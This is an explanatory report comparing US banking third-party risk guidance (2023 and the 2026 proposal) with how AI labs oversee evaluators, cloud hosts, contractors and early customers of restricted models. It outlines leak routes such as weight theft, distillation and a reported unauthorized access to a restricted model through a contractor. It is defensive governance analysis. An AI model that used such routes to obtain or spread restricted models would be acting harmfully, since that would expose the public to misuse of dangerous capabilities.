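# Controlling outside access to restricted AI models: how well US banking guidance on third parties fits AI labs

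## The banking guidance and the outsiders who reach restricted AI models

A restricted model is one that its developer has not released or has opened only to selected users. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, keep some models in-house for months before releasing them. They open others only to selected users, often because they think the model is too dangerous for everyone to use, and sometimes because they lack the computing power to serve everyone.

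A lab can rarely test, host and improve a restricted model by itself. Outside testers find things that the lab's own staff miss, and governments are more inclined to believe their findings. Another company usually owns the computers, and many of the people who write and grade the training data work for other companies. The lab also learns how a model behaves in real work by letting a few companies use it early. But each outsider the lab gives access to adds a way for the model to get out, whether through theft, a shared password, or a supplier's supplier the lab has never heard of.

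US banks have dealt with a related problem for longer than AI labs have. They hand payments, record-keeping and customer service to outside firms, and their regulators have published guidance on the risks for more than two decades. The fullest version, from June 2023, is still current, but a September 2026 proposal would replace it. Both cover third parties, meaning outside organisations that have a business arrangement with a bank (or, by extension, a lab), whether or not it involves payment or a contract.

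### Who gets access, and to what

Evaluators are outside bodies that test a model's capabilities, its risks or the strength of its safeguards. Some are private, like the Californian non-profit METR, and some belong to governments, like the UK's AI Security Institute. The simplest access a lab can give them is an interface through which they send queries and read the answers. That is enough for some tests but not others, because a model with its safeguards on refuses many dangerous requests. Refusals show that the safeguards held on those attempts, but not how much the model could do for someone who got past them. To measure that, an evaluator needs deeper access, such as a version with the safeguards removed, a view of the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or permission to train the model a little further. The outsider with the best reason to ask for access may therefore hold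 the version that, apart from the model itself, would do the most harm in the wrong hands.

Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as files on the machines that run the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer. Many labs keep them on machines owned by a cloud host, a company whose computers a lab uses to train, store or serve its models. Anthropic, for instance, relies heavily on Amazon and Google, while Google DeepMind uses its parent company's data centres. No lab intends to give its host a usable copy of the weights, and encryption and access rules can make it hard for the host's employees to read them. But the host runs the buildings, the hardware and much of the software that those protections depend on. Some hosts also sell access to the models they store, which adds another group of users.

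Contractors are the most varied group. They produce training data, grade a model's answers, write software or try to break into the lab's systems to find weak spots. A worker who grades answers sees the model's output, often through a rating tool, and may be able to query the model directly. Someone who writes chemistry problems for training may never use the model and may hold only data and documents. A security tester may have a login to internal systems that customers never see. Contractors often pass work to subcontractors, who usually have no contract with the lab.

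The remaining outsiders are selected customers, which are companies or public bodies that get a restricted model before others do, or instead of them. They usually query it through an interface, much as they would a public model. They are hard to oversee because each customer can bring in so many users. It may open the model to hundreds of employees or build it into its own software, and the lab may never learn who is using it. Nobody can download the weights through an ordinary query interface, but a patient user can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation.

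These kinds of access differ most in what the lab can still do after something goes wrong. It can cut off a login in minutes, leaving the user with only the answers already received. It cannot recall a copy of the weights or a document. Documents do go out of date, and one that only describes a training method does far less damage than a copy of the weights, but one that shows where a safeguard failed in testing could help an attacker more than a week of queries. The group an outsider belongs to is a poor guide to the danger, because the same evaluator may hold a draft report in one project and a model without safeguards in the next. A lab therefore has to consider both the access it grants and who receives it.

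### The 2023 guidance

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. On 6 June 2023 they jointly issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* because they wanted consistent supervision and had seen banks' outside relationships grow in number and variety. It replaced the FDIC's 2008 guidance, the separate guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC had each issued in 2013, and the OCC's 2020 answers to frequently asked questions. A 2002 OCC bulletin on foreign suppliers stayed in place as a supplement.

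The draft, published in July 2021, drew 82 comment letters. Some commenters found it too prescriptive, while others asked for minimum standards or for more detail about what supervisors expected. The agencies kept to broad principles that each bank adapts to its own size and risks. But Federal Reserve Governor Michelle Bowman said she "cannot support" the final text, according to RegReport's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023), and pointed to the practical aids and tools that had accompanied the Federal Reserve's earlier guidance.

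The guidance from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC has a very wide scope. It covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise", and says a relationship may exist with neither a contract nor payment. Its examples include outsourced services, independent consultants, referral arrangements, joint ventures and services from a bank's own affiliates. Commenters had asked the agencies to count only material relationships, or only those that are continuous or rest on a written contract. The agencies refused because, they said, these relationships keep changing and a narrow term might miss new ones that carry risk. They noted that a broad term does not require a bank to monitor every supplier equally closely.

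Under this definition, an evaluator who tests a model unpaid, with only a few emails as an agreement, is a third party, and so is a sister company that runs the data centre. An evaluator would not be exempt on the grounds that its job is to check others, since the agencies treat a service that a bank hires to assess third parties as another third party to manage.

It is unclear whether the guidance covers all customers. The 2021 draft stated that business arrangements generally exclude customer relationships. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC removed that sentence from the final text because some business relationships have features of a customer relationship, and they thought removing it would reduce ambiguity. Some ambiguity remains because they did not state that all customers count. For a bank, the question arises mainly with firms that both buy from it and work with it. For a lab, it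 applies to one of the four groups. A company with early access to a restricted model is often both a customer and a tester, paying for the model and reporting its faults. By the agencies' reasoning, the guidance covers that relationship. Whether it covers a company that only pays is less clear, though a stolen password would expose the model just as badly in either case.

The agencies hold a bank that uses a third party responsible for operating safely and lawfully, to the same extent as if it did the work in-house. If a payment processor mistreats the bank's customers, the bank is still responsible. Applied to a lab, this rule would treat a leak through a contractor as the lab's own failure, which seems right. But the rule covers work done on the bank's behalf, so it fits some outsiders better than others. Cloud hosts and contractors work for a lab, while a selected customer may do no work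 for it, and the risk then comes entirely from what the lab has given the customer. The 2023 guidance does cover access to a bank's systems and confidential information, but as one of many considerations, most of which help a bank judge whether a third party will do its job competently and lawfully.

### Advice on top of legal duties

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC write that their 2023 guidance lacks "the force and effect of law" and creates no new requirements. Federal law does require banks to operate in a safe and sound manner, and the agencies have set standards for this under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. They have also set information security standards under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The guidance describes what the agencies regard as good practice in managing third parties within those duties. A bank does not break the law merely by departing from the guidance,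 but if its careless supplier then loses customers' data, the bank may still have fallen short of the security standards.

The binding rules changed on 27 August 2026, when the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule defining an "unsafe or unsound practice". *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026), by the accounting firm PwC, describes the change as raising the standard supervisors must meet to act against a bank.

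None of these banking statutes applies to AI labs as developers of models. A lab that adopted the 2023 guidance would get its advice, but not the legal duty behind it or the examiners who review how banks carry it out. Much of the guidance's influence on banks comes from that duty and those examinations.

### Five stages of a relationship

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC organize their guidance by the stages of a third-party relationship, starting with planning, before the bank has chosen anyone. The bank considers what the relationship is for and whether it suits the bank's strategy and appetite for risk. It estimates the cost, including changes to its own staff and systems. It considers whether the third party will use subcontractors or work from abroad, and what access that party will have to the bank's systems, buildings and confidential information. It also considers whether it has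 the people and expertise to oversee the arrangement, and plans how it would move the activity to another supplier or take it back. If the activity is critical, which roughly means its failure could seriously hurt the bank or its customers, the plan may go to the board of directors for approval.

Most of this transfers to a lab with little change. The question about the bank's own capacity may be the most useful, since a lab can create an account far faster than it can find someone to monitor how people use it. The treatment of foreign suppliers also applies, with the agencies looking at where the work happens and whose law governs it. A foreign firm's American subsidiary is not considered foreign-based if its operations are in the United States, but an American firm is to the extent that it sends the work abroad. A data contractor with an office in San Francisco and a subcontractor in Nairobi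 would be foreign-based for the work done in Nairobi.

The next stage is due diligence, in which the bank checks a third party before committing itself, and checks more thoroughly where the risk is greater. The two sides then negotiate a written contract that sets out their rights and duties. The bank monitors the third party for as long as the relationship lasts. At termination, it ends the relationship and moves the activity elsewhere, brings it in-house or stops it. The agencies want people with knowledge of areas such as technology, compliance and law to be involved at every stage, with outside help if the bank's own staff lack the expertise. They also warn that not all of their examples will apply to every relationship.

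A sequence like this assumes that a relationship has a recognisable beginning, but a lab's relationships often grow gradually. A company might start with the public model, join an early trial of the next one, and a few months later ask for a version with fewer safeguards so that it can do security research. If the lab planned only at the start, its plan would not cover this later access. In their 2023 guidance, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC partly address this problem by recommending periodic assessments of whether each relationship's risks have changed. A lab would do better to reassess the risks whenever access changes, because a yearly review could come eleven months after the company received the more dangerous version.

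### The 2026 proposal

On 11 September 2026 the same three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, proposed guidance to replace the 2023 text. They announced it in a joint release, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), and published the text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, four days later. Comments were originally due on 16 November, but on 13 November the agencies extended the deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Federal Reserve gave the same extension to a companion guide for small community banks. Once the new text is final, the three bank agencies plan to rescind their existing guidance and the NCUA plans to rescind its own.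 As of 6 December 2026, the 2023 guidance remains in effect.

The agencies describe the change as a move "away from overly broad, process-driven approaches". They now consider the 2023 guidance too detailed. It warned that newer kinds of third party may bring elevated risks, and the agencies acknowledge that some readers took this as a reason to avoid such third parties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal also refers to an executive order of May 2026 that directs the government to remove regulatory obstacles for financial technology companies.

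Banks had been pressing in the same direction. In May 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, publicised a report arguing that supervisors put too much weight on complete paperwork at the start of a relationship and too little on continuous monitoring. One of its main examples was AI models, which change constantly and may behave differently in different settings, so a single initial check soon loses its value. The association was concerned with banks that buy AI, but labs that supply it have the same problem. A lab may approve an outsider to use one version of a model and then replace that version with a more capable one under the same login.

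The proposal replaces the five stages with four components. A bank would identify and assess the risks of a relationship, oversee them in proportion to their significance, make an informed decision about residual risk (the risk that remains after controls are in place), and set up suitable governance. Morrison Foerster considers this similar to the old life cycle but less detailed, since the agencies have dropped the lists of factors to consider in areas such as contract negotiation and ongoing monitoring.

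Suppose an evaluator asks a lab for a version of a restricted model without safeguards. Under the first component, the lab would ask who might misuse that version and how it might leak. Under the second, it might limit access to a few named testers and record every query. A determined tester could still photograph the screen, so under the third component someone has to decide whether to accept that risk or refuse the request. Governance determines who makes that decision and who is told if it turns out badly.

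The third component, risk acceptance, is the largest change of approach. When the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC consulted on the 2021 draft, some commenters asked them to let a bank openly accept the risk of a relationship instead of doing full due diligence. The agencies responded with general remarks about fitting oversight to risk. The 2026 proposal addresses risk acceptance separately. In it, the agencies state that they do not expect banks to eliminate third-party risk entirely, and that examiners will take account of a bank's "reasonable judgment" in assessing it. Morrison Foerster notes that the 2023 guidance contained no such deference. Like that guidance, the proposal would not be binding, and departing from it would not by itself be grounds for supervisory action.

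Openness about residual risk is an improvement for a lab, because any useful outside access to a model carries some danger, and it is better for a named person to accept that danger than for nobody to notice it. But when a bank accepts a risk, much of the possible loss falls on the bank itself, so the agencies can reasonably leave much to its judgment. If someone steals a model's weights and uses them to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision to accept the risk. The agencies also want banks and examiners to focus on material financial risks and violations of law. A lab that looked only for those could rate a relationship as minor if the lab stood to lose little money and broke no rule, even though the relationship gave an outsider the means to do serious harm.

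## Deciding which relationships need the strictest oversight

A large bank has too many third parties to examine each one closely, so it ranks them and spends most of its effort on those at the top. If it ranks a dangerous supplier as harmless, it will check that supplier lightly, sign a standard contract and seldom look at the relationship again. The 2023 guidance and the 2026 proposal rank third parties by different tests, and a lab that borrowed either one would probably rank some of its most dangerous relationships too low.

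### Inventory and critical activities in the 2023 guidance

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC start with a complete inventory of third-party relationships. They write that keeping one, and periodically assessing the risks of each relationship, helps a bank see whether its risks have changed and adjust its oversight. Because they define a relationship broadly, the inventory has to include arrangements with no payment or contract, which makes it harder to compile than a list of suppliers. For example, the accounts department may not know about a partner that refers customers for free.

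A lab would have the same difficulty with unpaid evaluators, who would appear in its list of user accounts but not in its payment records. A contractor that received a confidential report by email might appear in the payment records, but they wouldn't show that it has the report. The lab would have to combine the two lists and then ask its research teams what else they have shared, and with whom.

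Once it has the inventory, the bank gives more rigorous oversight to relationships that support "higher-risk activities, including critical activities". The agencies describe three characteristics of a critical activity:

- it could cause the bank to face significant risk if the third party fails to meet expectations;
- it could have significant impacts on customers;
- it could have a significant impact on the bank's financial condition or operations.

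Any one of these grounds can be enough, and the agencies offer them as examples, so a bank may add others. Card processing would usually qualify on all three. If the processor fails, customers cannot pay for their shopping, and the bank loses fees and has to deal with complaints.

Banks can decide which relationships need the strictest oversight in two ways. Some assign a risk level to every relationship. Others identify their critical activities first and then look for the third parties that support them. The agencies accept either approach, provided the method is sound. Starting from activities is quicker, but it can include suppliers that hardly matter, such as a data centre's groundskeeping firm. Some commenters on the 2021 draft wanted the agencies to recognise that a relationship can involve a critical activity without being critical itself. The OCC had already made that point in its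 2020 FAQs, and the agencies drew on it in the final text.

A lab has a stronger reason to go through its relationships one by one. Suppose it instead listed its activities, such as training models, testing them and serving them to customers, and then asked who supports each. A company with early access to a restricted model may support none of these activities, so the lab would never rank it, even though the company can use a model that the public cannot.

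### Why the agencies let each bank choose

The 2021 draft guidance from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC tied critical activities to "significant bank functions" and to significant investments of resources. Commenters asked whether a particular sum would make an investment significant, and some asked the agencies to merge the overlapping terms. The agencies dropped both phrases as imprecise and left each bank to identify its own critical activities, without a threshold or a fixed list.

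The agencies' main reason was that an activity can be critical for one bank and not for another. A small bank that rents its entire record-keeping system from one company could not operate without it, while a large bank with its own engineers might manage without it for several days. The agencies also wanted a text that banks of any size could use. Some commenters asked them to adopt the definitions in an earlier paper on operational resilience, but that paper addresses domestic banks with more than $250 billion in assets, or more than $100 billion and certain other risk characteristics. The agencies let those banks use its definitions but did not require other banks to do so.

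The banking agencies rejected commenters' suggestion of lighter treatment for a bank's own affiliates and for firms that another regulator already supervises. They replied that such relationships may not always carry less risk, and that banks should not assume a lower level "based solely on the type of a third party". Labs would do well to apply the same rule to government evaluators and famous universities, because an organization's reputation is weak evidence of how it stores passwords.

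The case for letting each lab decide which relationships are serious is weaker when the worry is a leak. Labs, like banks, differ in how much they depend on a given cloud host, and each lab is the best judge of its own dependence. But the damage a thief could do with stolen weights depends on what the model can do, and hardly at all on which lab lost them. If two labs have equally capable models and give outsiders the same access, there is little reason for one to rank the relationship as serious and the other as routine.

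### Higher-risk relationships in the 2026 proposal

The 2026 proposal, which is still open for comment, drops the concept of critical activities. A bank would instead consider the size and likelihood of the potential harm from a relationship. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or regulation, or if there is a material likelihood of a disruption that could materially harm the bank's financial condition.

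The firm expects many relationships that banks now treat as critical to meet the new definition. Some probably would not, because harm to customers would no longer be enough on its own. If a supplier's failure locked customers out of their accounts for a day, the 2023 guidance would give the bank a clear reason to call the activity critical. Under the proposal, the failure would also have to involve a breach of law or a material loss to the bank.

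The likelihood condition makes sense for a bank with limited staff, which should not spend time on suppliers that almost never fail. It is harder to apply to model theft. Banks have decades of experience with outages and fraud, but labs have few comparable cases from which to estimate how often a given kind of evaluator or host will lose control of its access. An official who has to state a probability can easily settle on a low one, which removes the relationship from the higher-risk group no matter how much harm a theft would do.

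The agencies would also relax their guidance on keeping an inventory of third-party relationships. According to Morrison Foerster, they now say only that an inventory "may be useful", and that banks may decide against extensive inventories of relationships that pose limited risk. Their examples of such relationships are clerical and administrative tasks, professional support such as auditing and legal advice, and office support such as physical security.

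This exemption could spare a bank a lot of pointless record-keeping, but several of its examples suit a lab poorly. Evaluators do work that resembles auditing, and they may have a model with its safeguards removed. Outside lawyers may hold documents about a model that the public does not know exists. Security guards have physical access to the machines. The exemption covers only relationships that pose limited risk, so a careful lab would keep all of these in its inventory, but a busy one might leave evaluators out because "auditing" is among the examples. The examples also sort third parties by occupation, which is close to the shortcut that three of the same agencies rejected in 2023.

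Leaving a relationship out of the inventory is also a hard mistake to correct. If an auditor starts with public documents and receives a login six months later, nobody will reassess the relationship, because it is not on the list. A lab could shorten its inventory more safely by sorting relationships by access. It would list anyone who can reach a restricted model, its weights or papers about its weaknesses, whatever their job, and leave out suppliers without that access, such as caterers.

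### Four outsiders under both tests

A lab might have four outside relationships. A cloud host stores the weights of the lab's newest model and serves it to customers. An evaluator with six employees has three weeks to test, through an interface, a version without safeguards. Several other organizations are doing similar tests. A data contractor writes exam questions for training and has no access to any model. A software company is paying to use the model, with its safeguards on, two months before release.

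The agencies did not write either test for AI labs, so the classifications below are inferences from the tests' wording. The last column adds a factor that neither test measures directly.

| Relationship | Supports a critical activity? (2023 guidance) | Higher-risk? (2026 proposal) | Possible harm to outsiders from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host holding the weights | Yes. An outage would cut off customers and stop much of the lab's work. | Probably, if a costly outage is likely enough. | Very high. A thief could run the model indefinitely. |
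| Small evaluator with deep access | Unclear. The lab could manage without one tester, though a leak would be a failure to meet expectations. | Probably not. If the evaluator stopped work, the lab would lose one report. | High until the lab cuts off access. |
| Data contractor without model access | Possibly, if late data would delay an important model. | Possibly, if the delay would be expensive and is likely. | Low, unless it also holds sensitive documents. |
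| Early customer | Probably not. It does little or no work for the lab. | Probably not, unless it provides much of the lab's revenue. | Moderate or high, depending on the model. |

A lab that followed either test could easily oversee the contractor more strictly than the evaluator. The contractor can hold up a training run, which costs money, while the lab would barely notice the evaluator's absence. But a criminal would gain more by breaking into the evaluator, because the contractor's exam questions would be of little use to them.

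A test based on disruption rightly ranks the cloud host highest, but mostly because an outage would be expensive. Suppose the lab keeps a spare copy of the weights with a second host that serves no customers. Nobody outside the lab would notice if the second host went offline for a week, so the test would rank it near the bottom, even though it holds the same files as the first.

Someone can copy a model's weights without interrupting service to customers, and the lab may not find out for months. The proposal's definition depends on what happens if a relationship is disrupted, so it could miss this kind of loss. The 2023 wording is better here, because a third party that keeps working but loses a secret has still failed to meet expectations.

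Both tests also mainly measure harm to the institution. This is a reasonable approximation for a bank, because protecting its finances also protects many other people. If a supplier's failure ruins a bank, depositors lose access to their money, the FDIC's insurance fund may have to pay, and other banks may suffer too. In 2023 the agencies also counted significant impacts on customers. But if someone uses a lab's stolen model to attack a town's water company, the people harmed may never have been the lab's customers, and the lab's finances may suffer little.

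### How far "significant risk" can stretch

Someone defending the 2023 guidance could reply that it already covers all this, because a lab could call a leak a "significant risk" and treat any relationship that might cause one as supporting a critical activity. There is some support for this reading in the text. The three characteristics are only illustrations, and critical activities are only some of the higher-risk activities that call for closer oversight. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC also tell banks to consider, when planning a relationship, whether the third party will have access to their systems and confidential information. A lab could give its evaluator the strictest oversight without departing from the guidance.

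The difficulty is that the first characteristic concerns significant risk to the bank itself. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies describe the risks of using third parties as operational, compliance and strategic, and they name financial loss and operational disruption as possible results of poor management. Harm to a stranger counts only when it also harms the bank, through a lawsuit, a fine or lost business.

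A lab will bear some of the damage that a leak does to other people, but perhaps not enough to change how it ranks its risks. In an invented example, a leak has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would do $50 billion of damage to others, of which the lab would end up bearing $1 billion. An outage at the cloud host has a 10% chance and would cost the lab $200 million. The lab's expected loss is $10 million from the leak and $20 million from the outage, so the outage is twice as serious for the lab. Once the damage to others counts in full, the leak is about 25 times as serious as the outage. Stricter liability would make the lab bear more of that damage, but a company cannot pay out more than it has, and victims may never be able to show which lab's model an attacker used.

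A lab that lets a dangerous model escape could lose the trust of customers and governments, and it is free to count that reputation risk when it ranks its relationships. Bank supervisors, however, are moving away from reputation risk. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) include a final rule of 7 April that prohibits regulators from using it and a bulletin of 2 June that removes references to it from bank supervision. A lab that modelled its ranking on current banking practice would therefore lose one of the main ways to count harm to outsiders as a risk to itself.

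The meaning of a phrase as broad as "significant risk" depends on who interprets it. The staff who rank a relationship may be the same people who want the test finished or the customer signed, and a high ranking means more work and delay. They can read the phrase narrowly and still comply with the text. The 2023 guidance permits a sensible ranking, but nothing in its wording would lead a reluctant lab to one.

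The 2026 definition is harder to adapt to AI labs because it refers specifically to disruption, breaches of law and the bank's financial condition. The proposal's general advice to weigh the size and likelihood of potential harm could be more useful to a lab, as long as the lab counted harm to anyone and ignored the proposal's narrower definition.

### What a lab's ranking would have to measure

The four cases suggest a different way to rank relationships by the risk of leaks, based on the depth of access, the model's capability and whether the lab can revoke access. This ranking is an inference from the cases and is not in either banking text.

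Access ranges from querying a model with its safeguards on to holding its weights. In between are querying it without safeguards and having permission to train it further, which can remove safeguards. The lab should also consider whether an outsider's access lets it change a model. A data contractor that cannot run any model ranks lowest for leak risk, but it could still slip harmful examples into the training data.

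Deep access to a model matters little if the model is not very capable. A model's full weights are hardly worth stealing if anyone can download a stronger model, while someone could do real damage with a few hundred queries to a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The lab would use its own tests of dangerous capabilities to judge this, but it often brings in an evaluator because it does not yet know what a model can do. Until the results arrive, it would have to assume that the new model is at least as dangerous as its predecessor, and probably more so.

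If a lab can revoke access, it can limit how long the harm lasts, so a login it can close is less worrying than a copy of the weights. A relationship that gives deep, irrevocable access to a highly capable model needs the strictest oversight, even if the lab pays the other party nothing.

A lab would be safer putting a relationship in the top group whenever the model is highly capable and the outsider either has it without safeguards or holds something the lab cannot take back. It should not average these measures. If it scored each from one to five and added them up, an evaluator with an extremely dangerous model might get a middling total just because the lab could close the account quickly, even though an attacker might need only an afternoon of access.

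Under that rule, both cloud hosts belong in the top group, even the one that serves no customers. The evaluator also belongs there during its three weeks of access, and can move down afterward, depending on what its report contains. The early customer ranks lower while the safeguards stay on, but would move up if it asked for a version without them. Adding another 300 users would not deepen the customer's access, but it would give the lab more people to oversee.

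The lab would still need something like the banking tests, which are quite good at finding the suppliers it cannot do without, and the data contractor might be one of them. A lab could therefore rank each relationship twice, once for the damage if the third party stops working and once for the damage if its access leaks, and let the higher ranking decide how strict the oversight should be. The two risks need different remedies, since a spare cloud host protects against an outage but leaves another copy of the weights to guard.

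The ranking for leaks deliberately leaves out likelihood. How likely an outsider is to lose control of its access depends on its staff, security and suppliers, which the lab learns about mainly by checking. If the lab ranked a familiar evaluator low because it seemed trustworthy, it would skip the checks that could show whether that trust was justified.

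## Checking a third party before granting access

A lab can estimate how much damage a leak would do by looking at the model's abilities and the access it plans to grant. To estimate how likely a leak is, it has to examine the third party before granting access, because it can't recall a copied file. Banks call these advance checks due diligence.

### What a bank is trying to find out

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC state in their 2023 guidance (Federal Register, 2023) that due diligence helps a bank's managers decide whether a relationship would serve the bank's goals and whether the bank could identify, monitor and control the risks. The bank considers whether the third party can do the work as expected, follow the bank's policies, obey the law and operate safely.

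The checks go deeper for riskier relationships and can change along the way. If a bank finds something worrying, the agencies suggest that it consider widening its enquiries or changing its methods. For example, it might visit the supplier instead of sending another questionnaire.

The agencies also warn against relying solely on past experience with a third party, because the checks should fit the work it is about to do. For example, an evaluator that handled a public model well may never have had to protect a version without safeguards. Labs may need this advice more than banks do, because researchers at labs and evaluators often know one another, and some have worked at both. A lab can easily assume that a former colleague's organization is careful.

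### The fourteen factors

The agencies list fourteen factors that a bank typically considers, depending on the risk. Four concern the third party as a business. The bank looks at the company's strategy, including any merger that might affect the work. It checks who owns the company, whether it has the licences it needs, and whether it or its owners are under US sanctions. It reads the accounts and considers pending lawsuits and debts. It considers how much experience the company has, how it has handled complaints, and whether its marketing matches what it can do.

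A fifth factor is the staff. The bank considers the qualifications of key people and whether people with access to its systems or confidential information undergo periodic background checks. It also checks whether the company trains its employees and has a procedure for removing unsuitable ones.

Four more factors are the company's risk management, information security, information systems and physical security. The bank finds out who is responsible for what, and whether independent auditors test the company's controls. On information security, it might look for multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and for the results of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. It also checks whether the company fixed the problems the testers found. On physical security, it looks at the security of the buildings and whether employees lose access to them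 when they leave the company.

The bank then reviews the company's plans for recovering from a disruption, its process for reporting incidents and its insurance. The last two factors are the company's reliance on subcontractors and its contracts with other parties, either of which could create risks that the bank would otherwise miss.

Only about half of these factors help a lab much in judging the risk of a leak, mainly those on staff, controls, incident reporting and subcontractors. The others mostly help to predict whether a third party will do its job and stay in business. None of the fourteen directly covers why a third party wants access, because in most of the relationships the agencies have in mind, the bank decides what the third party will do. A lab would have to add that question for anyone who asks to use a model for their own purposes.

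### When a third party cannot or will not answer

Some third parties have only a short history, refuse site visits, or may not share what the bank wants to see. In the Federal Register text, the agencies advise banks to record what they could not find out, understand the risk this leaves, and consider how to reduce it, but do not tell them to reject these third parties. A bank may look for other evidence, add controls or monitoring, or consider a different third party.

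Suppose an evaluator with six employees wants a version of a model without safeguards but has never had an independent security audit, because an audit would cost more than the project pays. The lab would first record that nobody independent has examined how the evaluator stores its test results. It could then seek other evidence by commissioning a short penetration test or talking to another lab that has worked with the evaluator. As an added control, it could supply locked-down laptops to keep the results off the evaluator's own systems. This would protect the model well, but it might also let the lab watch the evaluator's testers at work, which is awkward if they are supposed to be independent.

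Choosing another third party is often harder for a lab than for a bank. Many companies can process payments, but few can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The lab could run the test itself, but then it wouldn't get the outside opinion it wanted.

Recording what it could not find out about a third party helps the lab decide what to monitor most closely once access begins. If the evaluator's systems later leak, a reviewer can check the record to see whether the lab knew about the weakness. The lab should also record why the information is missing. A government evaluator may be legally barred from describing its security, and a young company may have no audit to show. Both are much less worrying than a company that could name the people who will use the model but refuses to.

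The 2026 proposal would make this stage easier for young firms. According to Morrison Foerster, the agencies recognise that a bank may decide that other factors "offset or compensate for" a short history, a refusal of site visits or missing information. The 2023 guidance covers the same three problems but treats them as limitations for the bank to document and mitigate. The proposal gives more weight to a firm's other strengths. The law firm does not expect banks to be less strict with their financial technology partners, because banks would remain liable for what those partners do in regulated banking activities.

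This change suits evaluators because the field is too young for many of them to have a long record, and a two-year-old organization can have excellent security. But a lab should accept a strength as making up for a weakness only if it addresses the same danger. For example, if the lab doesn't know how an evaluator stores data, keeping all the data on the lab's own machines might make up for that, but having skilled researchers would not.

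### Shared checks and certificates

Dozens of banks may send the same supplier nearly identical questionnaires. The agencies therefore let a bank supplement its own due diligence by using industry consortiums, consulting other organizations or working with other banks, as long as the banks comply with antitrust law. A bank may also read a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, in which an outside accountant examines the supplier's controls, or accept a certificate that the supplier meets a recognized standard.

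A bank that relies on outside checks is still responsible for the decision, for practical as well as legal reasons. A certificate may cover a different product, or a part of the company the bank will never deal with. The same supplier can also pose a small risk to one bank and a large one to another. The agencies therefore want a bank to consider how well the outside checker does its work and how far the results apply to the bank's own plans.

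Some in banking want to take sharing much further. A draft plan from July 2026, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), describes a voluntary body that would set standards for suppliers and a linked programme that would certify them. Independent assessors would examine a supplier or a particular product, using questionnaires, tests and sometimes site visits. A registry would show the scope, date and limits of each certificate. Banks could still use suppliers without a certificate.

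In August, the FDIC was in early discussions with bank trade groups about a certifying body of this kind, according to *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026). A voluntary organization, the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, launched in November to streamline checks on technology suppliers, according to *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (Jaeger, 2026). The 2026 proposal would explicitly allow banks to take part in standard-setting organizations and risk management consortiums.

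Under the July draft, bank supervisors would let a bank rely on a certificate when choosing a supplier, and would not take action against the bank for choosing a certified one. They could still act if the bank then managed the supplier badly. The draft states that certification is not a safe harbour, and the bank formally stays responsible throughout. But a bank that faces no penalty for a poor choice has less reason to check anything beyond the certificate.

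Labs could use something similar for evaluators. One careful assessment of an evaluator's staff vetting and computer systems could replace five hurried ones and leave a small evaluator more time to test models. Each lab would still need to check that the certificate covered the access it planned to give, since systems that are secure enough for ordinary queries may not be secure enough for a model without safeguards. If the assessor missed a weakness, every lab that relied on the certificate would be exposed to it. A promise not to penalize a lab for choosing a certified evaluator would be hard to justify, because people outside the lab would suffer most of the harm from a leak.

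### Evaluators

A bank checks a supplier's finances because the supplier might go bankrupt before finishing the work. This matters less with a small evaluator, since its accounts are a poor guide to whether a lab can trust it with a model, although a failing organization might leave test data on servers that nobody looks after. Insurance also helps little, because a policy might reimburse some of the lab's costs but would not recover a leaked model.

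The lab learns far more from vetting staff. Under the agencies' factor on personnel, the lab would find out who will use the model, who has checked their identities and backgrounds, and how quickly they lose access when they leave. It could then approve named testers instead of the whole organization. If an evaluator with 40 employees needs only four of them on a project, the lab has no reason to give the other 36 a login.

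The lab should also check the evaluator's computers, which matter at least as much. It should know where the testers' login details and the model's answers will be stored, whether the testers use the same laptops for personal email, and whether anyone has recently tried to break in. If the evaluator wants to run the weights on its own machines, the lab should examine those machines about as thoroughly as its own. Access through an interface usually makes such a thorough check unnecessary, which is a good reason to prefer it whenever the test allows.

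The factor on contracts with other parties is also useful, because an evaluator may work for several competing labs. A lab could reasonably ask whether the same people will see its rivals' unreleased models and how the evaluator keeps the projects separate. It should not use these questions as an excuse to reject a critical evaluator.

### Contractors

A firm that supplies workers to a lab may have sound finances and a good SOC report even though its managers have never met thousands of its workers. The lab relies on each person who has a login or a confidential document, so it often has to check individual workers as well as the firm.

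A leak in April 2026 shows why AI labs should check third parties before granting them access. Anthropic had opened its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to only about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private chat group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They succeeded partly because one of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. They also guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company involved in AI training. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems.

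Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. Its members may just have been curious, and an ordinary background check would probably have missed that, since it mostly finds criminal records and false qualifications. Better vetting might have kept this worker out, but little in the account suggests it. A login that could not reach Mythos would have been a more dependable protection, as would a system that required more than knowing a model's location to use it.

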